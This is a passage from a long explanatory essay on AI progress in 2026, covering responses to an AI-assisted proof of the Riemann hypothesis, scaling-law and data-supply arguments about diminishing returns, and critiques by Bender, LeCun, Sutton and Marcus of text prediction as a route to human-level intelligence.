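Two days after Alpöge's announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) emphasises that an exceptional mathematician guided the work, and thinks current AI could not have done it alone.

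This is probably true of this proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person involved. Claude's failure in the summer is weaker evidence for this, because the later attempt could also build on OpenAI's October papers. The claim isn't true of AI in mathematics generally, since most of the October results needed only a prompt.

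Marcus also wrote that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and that, as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques. The page count came from Alpöge, who said the next day that it was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Marcus could not have known this, and 60,000 pages is hardly elegant either, but the shorter version appeared three days after his post. It was also too early to say whether the proof introduced new techniques. The long chain of theta lifts looks like one, but number theorists will have to judge how original it is.

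Marcus's most important argument is that Alpöge and Claude depended on Lean, a symbolic program, and on Mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Lean was certainly essential for trusting a proof that nobody could read, but its role in finding proofs is less clear. More than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof when they came out, so a model can solve open problems without one. But developers can use Lean to reward correct proofs in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the companies have not published how they trained these models. Marcus's argument therefore counts against the idea that a neural network needs no other kinds of software, but not against the network's own ability.

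He compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and did not lead to much else. The comparison describes the method poorly. Deep Blue used special chips and rules for judging positions, and it could only play chess. LLMs learn from general text, and the same kind of model also writes software and translates. The comparison works better as a forecast that progress will stay concentrated in areas where a program can check the answer.

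Yudkowsky starts from nearly the same premise but draws a much more alarming conclusion. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, and he thinks this includes improving AI. He and Marcus agree that checking made the progress possible, but they disagree about how much of the world can be checked.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Some mathematicians and philosophers object that a proof has little value if nobody understands it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and others could then use those ideas. A reader could also check the proof without trusting anyone.

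Many mathematicians are also sceptical about how useful AI-generated proofs are, according to Landymore. Some are angry that AI companies release results without thorough editing or review and leave others to verify them. Mathematicians also hope that a proof will teach them something and advance the field, but it probably won't if they can't follow it.

This complaint fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis well. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person". By 22 November Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the proof for the zeta function to thirteen hypotheses stated in traditional terms, but proves none of them outright. Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will probably take years.

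Not all AI proofs are so hard for humans to understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts understood OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis within two weeks, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

The objection is about what a proof is worth to people, which is separate from whether the system could find it. Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down many formulas without proofs, and other mathematicians needed decades to prove some of them, but nobody concludes that he lacked ability. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, accepts that AI systems now resolve major open questions autonomously and still argues that mathematics should aim at human understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, adds the practical reason that mathematicians could do new things with the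 ideas in OpenAI's October papers if they understood them.

Judging how original the results are depends partly on understanding the proofs. A new concept is something that others can use on other problems, so it is hard to recognise one in a proof that nobody has analysed. Leech and colleagues could make a first assessment of the weaker Riemann result because it came with a 199-page paper. The paper proves a new version of a sieve, a standard tool for counting primes, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. That is more than applying a known method, but it isn't a new concept. Four other papers in the same release already cite it.

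### The physics of 1905

Jeannot proposes a harder test: give an AI system all the scientific data available up to 1905, and see whether it discovers special relativity.

At that time, physics contained a conflict. In Newton's mechanics, if a train moves at speed v and a passenger throws a ball forward at speed u, the ball moves at u + v relative to the ground. But James Clerk Maxwell's theory gave light a single speed, c, and experiments had failed to find the differences that the Earth's motion should have caused. Einstein kept the speed of light constant and gave up the assumption that time passes equally for everyone. Speeds then combine as

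(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

If the passenger shines a torch instead, u is c, and the formula gives c again, whatever the speed of the train.

Jeannot objects that LLMs recombine their training data, while relativity required abandoning the existing framework. The proofs of 2026 don't refute this, because people had already stated each problem, and the definitions and axioms stayed fixed. A large part of Einstein's achievement in 1905 was seeing which assumption was wrong, and no program could have checked the answer.

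But the objection assumes that recombination can't lead to a new framework. Einstein also worked with existing material, and Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations in 1904 without giving up a true universal time. A system might therefore produce the right formulas but miss their meaning, and examiners would have to decide whether that counted. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1905 than LLMs learn from today.

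Jeannot wrote in June 2026 that the evidence gave no strong grounds for confidence that AI could make such a leap. Forecasts of what AI can't do have held up poorly since then. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035.

One of the October results has a little of what Jeannot is looking for. Mathematicians wanted to know whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. They had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The natural way to extend that result to fractions was to define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't need such a definition. Dropping a strategy that had long failed is still a much smaller step than giving up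 the idea of a universal time.

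## Diminishing returns and the supply of data

The mathematical results of 2026 came after years of predictions that LLMs would soon stop improving. Most of these predictions rest on the arguments that each improvement costs far more than the last and that developers are running out of training text. The predictions are hard to evaluate, partly because forecasters meant different things by "plateau".

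### Four kinds of plateau

Returns diminish when each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, and plateau when extra effort achieves almost nothing. LLMs have always had diminishing returns. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues pointed this out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and added that the trend must eventually level off because no model can predict text perfectly.

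At least four things can plateau, and any of them can do so without the others:

| What levels off | A plateau means that | This can happen while |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | more computation barely lowers it | reinforcement learning adds abilities that pretraining loss does not measure |
| Benchmark scores | new models score no higher on a test | ability keeps growing, because nobody can score above 100% |
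| Useful ability | new models do no more of the work people want done | scores keep rising on tests that resemble the training problems |
| Return on money | extra spending brings in no extra income | models improve but competition pushes prices down |

A single measure can be misleading. In experiments by Zhengxiao Du and co-workers, MMLU scores stayed flat while the loss was still falling.

### The cost of halving the loss

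The philosopher Toby Ord set out the argument from cost in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Kaplan and colleagues had found that, when developers divide their computation C in the best way, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). Ten times as much computation then lowers the loss by only 11%. Halving it takes

2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

times as much. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, computation has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if its cost grows as a fixed power, but they usually have powers of up to three in mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already paid for one halving, and that needing two more would probably mean "game over".

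The million-fold figure comes from Kaplan's formula, which has no floor. DeepMind's published formula has a floor of 1.69 and predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, so under that formula no amount of computation could halve the total loss. Halving the excess of 0.25 above the floor would take roughly 50 to 90 times the computation, based on the exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives for Chinchilla's version of the law. The computation needed to "halve the loss" therefore depends heavily on whether one means the total or the excess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats all such laws as fits to a limited range.

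The usual reply to Ord is that a small change in loss can bring a large change in ability. Kaplan and colleagues gave the example of adding a string of random tokens to every text. No model can predict these tokens, so every model's loss rises by the same amount. Each improvement is then a smaller fraction of the total loss, although the models have learned just as much. Real text also contains a lot that nobody could predict. In the detective novel discussed earlier, identifying the culprit hardly changes the average loss, but it is the hardest part of the book to get right.

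This reply weakens the argument from cost but doesn't show that scaling will continue to produce worthwhile gains. If loss is a poor guide to ability, the next reduction in loss could also bring no improvement that users notice.

Ord accepts much of the reply and adds an economic version of it. Even if quality rises slowly with spending, income may rise quickly with quality. A system that could replace half of all human labour would justify an enormous training run. When researchers found the scaling laws, training runs were still cheap enough that a large company could afford to make them thousands of times bigger. Ord concludes that yearly progress has been impressive but poor relative to the money spent.

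Ord cites estimates that computation grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of three. He thinks these improvements reduce the computation needed to reach any level of quality without making the curve less steep. That may be true of most refinements, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that switching from LSTMs to transformers did change the slope.

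Forecasts based on budgets can also miss improvements in how people use a finished model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, projected that AI-written programs would pass their tests about 65% of the time with a budget of $10 million, 75% with $100 million, and only 90% even with a trillion dollars. Record pass rates had already exceeded those projections because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

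### How much text is left

Under Chinchilla's rule, developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion, so a hundred times the computation requires ten times the text, and this requirement grows much faster than people write new text.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and co-workers at Epoch AI compared the supply of training text with demand for it. In the 2022 version, they predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, "likely before 2026". In the 2024 version, they estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, a forecast that is still open. They moved to later dates partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to work about as well as hand-picked sources.

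Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by earlier Qwen models. That total is equal to about an eighth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. Villalobos and co-workers found that training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, training sets would grow from Qwen3's size to 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close those companies are to that total.

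Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and co-workers studied this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with about 400 training runs and models of up to 9 billion weights. They fitted the formula

value = U + U × k × (1 − e^(−R/k))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and k is a constant of about 15.4. The formula gives these values for a trillion different tokens:

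| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion |

Training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but no amount of repetition makes a dataset worth more than about 16 times its size in new text. Repetition does not add to the 300 trillion tokens, because Villalobos and co-workers had already allowed for it in their estimate.

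DeepMind's formula gives a rough estimate of how much limited data raises a model's loss. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and by this formula its loss is 0.163 higher than it would be with unlimited data. With 300 trillion tokens the difference would be 0.036, or 0.010 with Epoch AI's corrected constants. So once developers had used all the public text, more text of the same kind would hardly lower the loss. This extrapolates far beyond the training runs behind the formula, and a small difference in loss may still matter for ability. But if it is roughly right, few predictions follow from the argument from data that don't already follow from the argument from cost.

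### Synthetic data and data efficiency

Synthetic data, which is text written by models, could add to the supply. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate if each generation trains on the output of the one before, because rare material gradually disappears. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid this collapse by adding synthetic text to the original text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what they do in practice.

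The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a model to rewrite source texts when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025. In one test, a model trained on ten passes over the original text scored 23.8% on a set of factual questions, while one trained on a single pass over each of ten rewritten versions scored 28.9%. Rewriting adds no facts, so the second model must have learned more of the facts already in the original text.

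Synthetic data can contain something new when a program checks it, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A solution that passes the check may not have existed before. The method works only for problems whose solutions can be checked reliably.

Another approach is to use more computation to learn more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and co-workers at Stanford trained models on only 200 million tokens. They penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, which reduces memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, these methods would match their baseline's loss with about a fifth of the data. They expected the gain to persist with more data, but 200 million tokens is far fewer than the trillions used to train large language models.

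Ord points out that people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, so it must be possible to learn from far less data. This does not show that a modified LLM can do it.

### Predictions from 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues made one of the earliest predictions of a plateau. At large scale, one of their formulas predicts a lower loss than another allows for the amount of text available. The conflict begins at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, with a trillion weights, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. They expected their scaling laws to break down by that point, and conjectured that transformers might reach their maximum performance there. They also warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

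Ord cites an estimate that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 23 times the conjectured maximum. Kaplan's formula did break down, in that Chinchilla's replaced it, but models kept improving well past that maximum.

The best-known prediction is in Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), published that March. The text is more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Returns had been diminishing all along, so that wording is hard to refute. His more specific claims are easier to check:

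| Marcus's claim in March 2022 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scaling laws are observations that "might not hold forever" | True of any fitted trend, but OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately a year later |
| Scaling was starting to falter on reasoning and common sense | Failed |
| Scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness | Partly held: newer models make fewer false statements but still make them |
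| The measures that improved did not capture "genuine comprehension" | Too vague to score without an agreed test |

Evidence against the claim about reasoning appeared almost immediately. In the chain-of-thought experiments of 2022, the largest PaLM model solved more than half of the school word problems when given examples with written steps, while the smallest failed nearly all of them. Without those examples, the test would have made scaling look much less useful.

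Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). That claim differs from predicting a plateau, but it has a basis in the essay, which described deep learning as only a small part of what trustworthy AI would need.

### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. According to OpenAI employees cited in The Information, Orion, the company's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and might be no better than earlier models at coding. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good data, and said that synthetic data was making Orion resemble older models.

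The report about Orion held up well. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The company had announced that this would be its last model without a chain of thought, but two months later it released GPT-4.1, which also lacked one. Whether pretraining itself had plateaued is less clear. Reuters paraphrased Sutskever without saying what he had measured, and the companies did not publish their models' losses. As The Obsolete Newsletter noted, Sutskever was also running a new company with much less money than its competitors, so he had a reason to play down the importance of scale.

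The newsletter's own forecast, that AI would keep improving but more slowly than in the dozen years since AlexNet, was less accurate. No single measure covers that whole period, but progress soon became faster than it had been just before the forecast. After the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

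At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever went further and said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He compared data to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet. He gave no date, and the phrase "as we know it" makes his prediction almost impossible to judge as right or wrong. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Google was still doing a new pretraining run for Gemini 4 in 2026. But developers now add midtraining and large amounts of synthetic text, so someone could reasonably say that pretraining as it was in 2020 has ended.

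### What 76% of researchers doubted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report on the future of AI research that it published in March 2025. Seventy-six percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This figure reflects whether experts thought LLMs were a *sufficient route* to human-level intelligence. People often cite it as evidence that experts expected a plateau, which the question did not cover. A researcher who expected 20 more years of fast progress, ending just short of AGI, would have given the same answer as one who expected progress to stop that summer.

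It is also too vague to score, because the question set no deadline and researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. It is unclear, too, whether "current AI approaches" included reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, which had been in commercial products for only months. If they did not, the models of 2026 resulted partly from the new approaches that the doubters thought necessary.

### Returns in late 2026

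Google has said something about where the gains in its Gemini 4 Argon model came from. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model scored 53 in September on Artificial Analysis' index of intelligence tests, 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class. The higher score came mainly from fewer false statements and better work as an agent. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the index but wrote 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000.

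*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score on its internal index to more computation and organisational investment. If so, scale still brings large gains, though at great expense. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital spending forecast for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Aragon Research. That money pays for running models and serving cloud customers as well as training.

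The argument from cost would be much weaker if AI could do the research that makes AI cheaper. Ord mentions this possibility as one reason for companies to accept such poor returns. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although AI was automating some parts of it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress. The two statements are compatible if AI speeds up some steps while others, such as long training runs, still limit the overall speed. Google's account may also have changed as its models improved.

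The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI's Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004 a question.

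These figures are consistent with Ord's because they describe the cost of repeating an achievement, while his describe the cost of the next one. Prices also fall more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors catch up. This is good for users, but it leaves developers little time to earn back what they spent to get ahead. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors subsidise AI companies' prices, so part of the fall may not come from better technology.

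### Refutation or confirmation?

LLMs kept improving through reinforcement learning and test-time compute (computation used while answering), which refutes the prediction that they would stop. But one would also expect developers to turn to these methods if more pretraining alone was not enough. The disappointing results of OpenAI's Orion model and base models' years of poor scores on the ARC reasoning benchmark suggest that it was not enough.

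But the evidence does not show that pretraining stopped helping. By Epoch AI's figure, models without long reasoning improved by 6 points a year, about as fast as the best models had improved before. Better post-training may explain some of that improvement, so it is only weak evidence about pretraining. Reasoning models also start from pretrained networks, and a better base model gives reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reward. The record therefore best fits the narrow prediction that developers would need something in addition to larger pretraining runs.

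The new methods also have diminishing returns. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, so each equal gain took several times as much computation as the last. The Obsolete Newsletter noted that OpenAI had left the actual amounts of computation off the axis.

But developers can gain a lot at first from a resource that nobody has used before, such as extra time for a model to think. OpenAI's Noam Brown gave an example in 2024 from poker programs, which are not LLMs. He said that letting one think for 20 seconds a hand had improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

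A company pays for pretraining once and can spread the expense over billions of answers, but it pays for the test-time compute used in long reasoning every time. The higher of o3's two scores on ARC-AGI-1, for example, took 172 times as much computation as the lower one. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the more expensive setting will take about two years to fall to the cheaper one's original price.

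## Whether text prediction lacks something essential

Diminishing returns make progress expensive, but enough money and data might still take LLMs to human-level intelligence. Some critics think no amount would, because the approach leaves out something that intelligence requires. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think the missing element is meaning, and Yann LeCun thinks it is knowledge of the physical world. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton thinks it is learning from the consequences of one's own actions, and Gary Marcus thinks it is the use of explicit symbols and rules.

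These critics mostly address text prediction, but developers now also train LLMs on images and on the results of running programs. An argument can therefore be right about text prediction without applying to a current model.

### Meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish between form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument is:

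1. To understand an expression, one has to connect it to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the connection.
4. A model trained only on form therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

They illustrate the third premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at statistics and learns to predict the replies, but it has never seen any of the things the messages are about. One day it cuts the cable and answers in one speaker's place. Small talk goes well. When the other speaker sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only repeat vague praise from similar exchanges. Then a bear attacks her, and she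 asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, and one of its continuations was advice to punch the bear and run to the store. When they had it complete "Three plus five equals", its answers included seven, six and ten. They described arithmetic as an external world that language refers to, and argued that no pure language model could do such sums. GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, solved two-digit additions perfectly the same year. This counts against the third premise, at least for abstract subjects.

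GPT-3 had also been trained on far more text than the octopus had seen, no doubt including a lot about bears. Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep thinking of new things to say and a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But this assumes that a system without access to the world can only memorise, which experiments can test.

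### Othello and planetary orbits

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the positions and colours of the discs already on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT on 20 million Othello games, each written as a list of squares. The network never received the rules or saw a board, so it was in much the same position as the octopus. Its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised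 games.

The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, small separate networks that predict the state of each square from the main network's internal activity. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the main network had random weights. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network's predicted moves then changed to fit the altered board.

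Neel Nanda and co-workers found that the Othello network records discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models, which recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025). Models trained on ordinary text develop something similar. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes research in which LLMs' internal representations placed cities on a rough map and historical figures along a timeline.

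These results refute the claim that a model trained on form can learn only surface statistics. They don't show that the Othello network understands its tokens in Bender and Koller's sense, since it could not point to a disc on a real board. But that may matter little for ability, because the woman on the island needs good advice about catapults, whether or not her adviser can recognize a coconut.

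A harder test is whether a model can use its internal picture of the world for a new purpose. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained the orbits with a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's mechanics, but its predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best matched these predictions, it found a different, nonsensical law for each of five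 samples, and some of these laws did not depend on distance.

Vafa and colleagues also qualified the Othello result. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the faulty board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves. That knowledge still helped with other tasks. A transformer pretrained on Othello learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

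In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many earlier positions the network received. With 100, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, in line with Kepler's description of orbits. With only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly, although it had been given no information about forces.

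The network with the longer view made better long-range predictions, which may explain why Newton's law did not emerge by itself. Training on prediction favours the description that predicts best, which may not be the one that explains most. So prediction can produce a world model (an internal representation of how a situation changes), but it does not reliably produce the one a scientist would want.

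Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three LLMs whose training data certainly included material about Newton. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the sizes at the other positions. Most of the results were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and all three models date from 2025.

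### The physical world

LeCun, who co-wrote the 2015 review of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to LLMs. His best-known argument compares the text an LLM reads with what a child sees. Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports a recent version. An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

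16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much data as the largest LLMs. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

The argument needs two premises: that text leaves out much of what people learn through their senses, and that human-level intelligence depends on this missing information. The calculation supports neither, because it measures the amount of raw data, not how much anyone can learn from it. By this measure, an hour of staring at a blank wall provides 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text. People blind from birth receive almost none of the visual data and still develop normal intelligence, although they learn from touch, sound and movement.

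LeCun has better evidence from robotics. According to ifeng's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that nobody had built a robot that could do tasks without training, or a car that could drive itself anywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He accepted that LLMs are excellent at programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve more predictable sequences than the physical world. The teenager has already spent some 17 years seeing and moving, so the driving lessons are closer to fine-tuning than to learning from scratch. But this also supports LeCun's argument, which is that AI needs that kind of pretraining.

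His other well-known argument concerns errors that build up as a model writes one token after another. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the probability that n steps are all correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, a model would complete 1,000 steps correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, but neither is true of current LLMs. Most tokens in a solution are easy to predict, so errors cluster at the difficult steps, and reasoning models often correct their mistakes. If a model makes errors at 1% of steps but corrects 99% of them, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the model completes 1,000 steps without one about 90% of the time. The ARC games that GPT-6 Astra completed took hundreds of moves.

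Training can also make a model less sensitive to its own errors. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, small errors in a planet's position grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. When they added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs, and its orbits became much more accurate. LeCun's formula still applies where mistakes are permanent, as when a robot drops a glass.

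His alternative to LLMs is a world model that learns mainly from video and other sensory data, using a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns a camera's current view into a list of numbers and does the same for the view a moment later. A second network, the predictor, estimates the later list from the earlier one and, in a robot, from the action taken in between. Training reduces the difference between the estimated list and the real one.

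A JEPA has the advantage of not having to predict every pixel. In a video of a street, it can ignore the exact movement of each leaf and track an approaching car. Its training needs a safeguard, because the encoder could otherwise make every prediction perfect by giving all scenes the same numbers. A robot can use such a model to compare possible actions and choose the ones whose predicted results are closest to its goal.

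Investors have put $1.03 billion into AMI, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September, an AMI vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase" and gave no product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

Research on JEPAs is progressing, mostly on simple robot tasks. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports 95.2% success on 20 tasks in tidy scenes, but only 56.5% when the scenes varied at random. Both figures are more than 15 points higher than those of an earlier JEPA system built on a pretrained LLM. *JEPA Dots* (2026) reports 84.9%, compared with about 69% for two systems that used an older JEPA. These are real improvements, but mainly over other JEPAs, and *La-JEPA*'s drop in varied scenes is the kind of weakness that LeCun criticises in other systems.

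*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports a late October result in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero found that a small model represented the world better than an LLM 660 times larger. The study appears to be *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), which measures how closely a text model's representations of captions match a vision network's representations of the corresponding images. With one vision network, small JEPAs scored 0.168, while pretrained language models scored between 0.09 and 0.16. With a different family of vision networks, the JEPAs only matched the best language model.

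The phrase "a better picture of the world" therefore overstates the result. The result also fits badly with LeCun's argument about children, because the small models learned from text, much of it written to accompany images. It suggests that the choice of text and the training objective matter, and that text contains more information about the visible world than LLMs extract from it.

World models can also be built with the methods behind LLMs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes. It generates what comes next from what came before, and World Labs says it improves with more training computation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a model may learn about actions and their effects by predicting the next token of sufficiently diverse data. If so, LeCun could be right that text is not enough, and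 developers could fix the problem by adding other data while keeping much the same methods.

### Learning from experience

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, doubts that other data would help a model that only learns to predict it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he argued that LLMs imitate people and don't learn for themselves what to do. In his view, an intelligent agent has goals, acts, and learns from what happens next. A base model instead learns to predict what a person wrote next. Once a company releases the model, its weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing lasting from its successes and failures. If it advises someone to water a dying plant less, for example, its weights stay the same whether or not the plant recovers.

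Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks more general methods may eventually beat LLMs too, because LLMs depend so heavily on what people have written.

In *The Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton propose an alternative in which agents learn over months or years from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's sleep and heart rate instead of from people's opinions of its advice. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

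Like AlphaProof, current LLMs learn partly from whether their own solutions work, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is the main reply to Sutton's objection that they only imitate. The objection is strong against the base models of 2020 but much weaker against the reasoning models of 2026. It still has some force because the rewards come mostly from problems with checkable answers, attempts usually last hours at most, and the learning ends before anyone uses the model.

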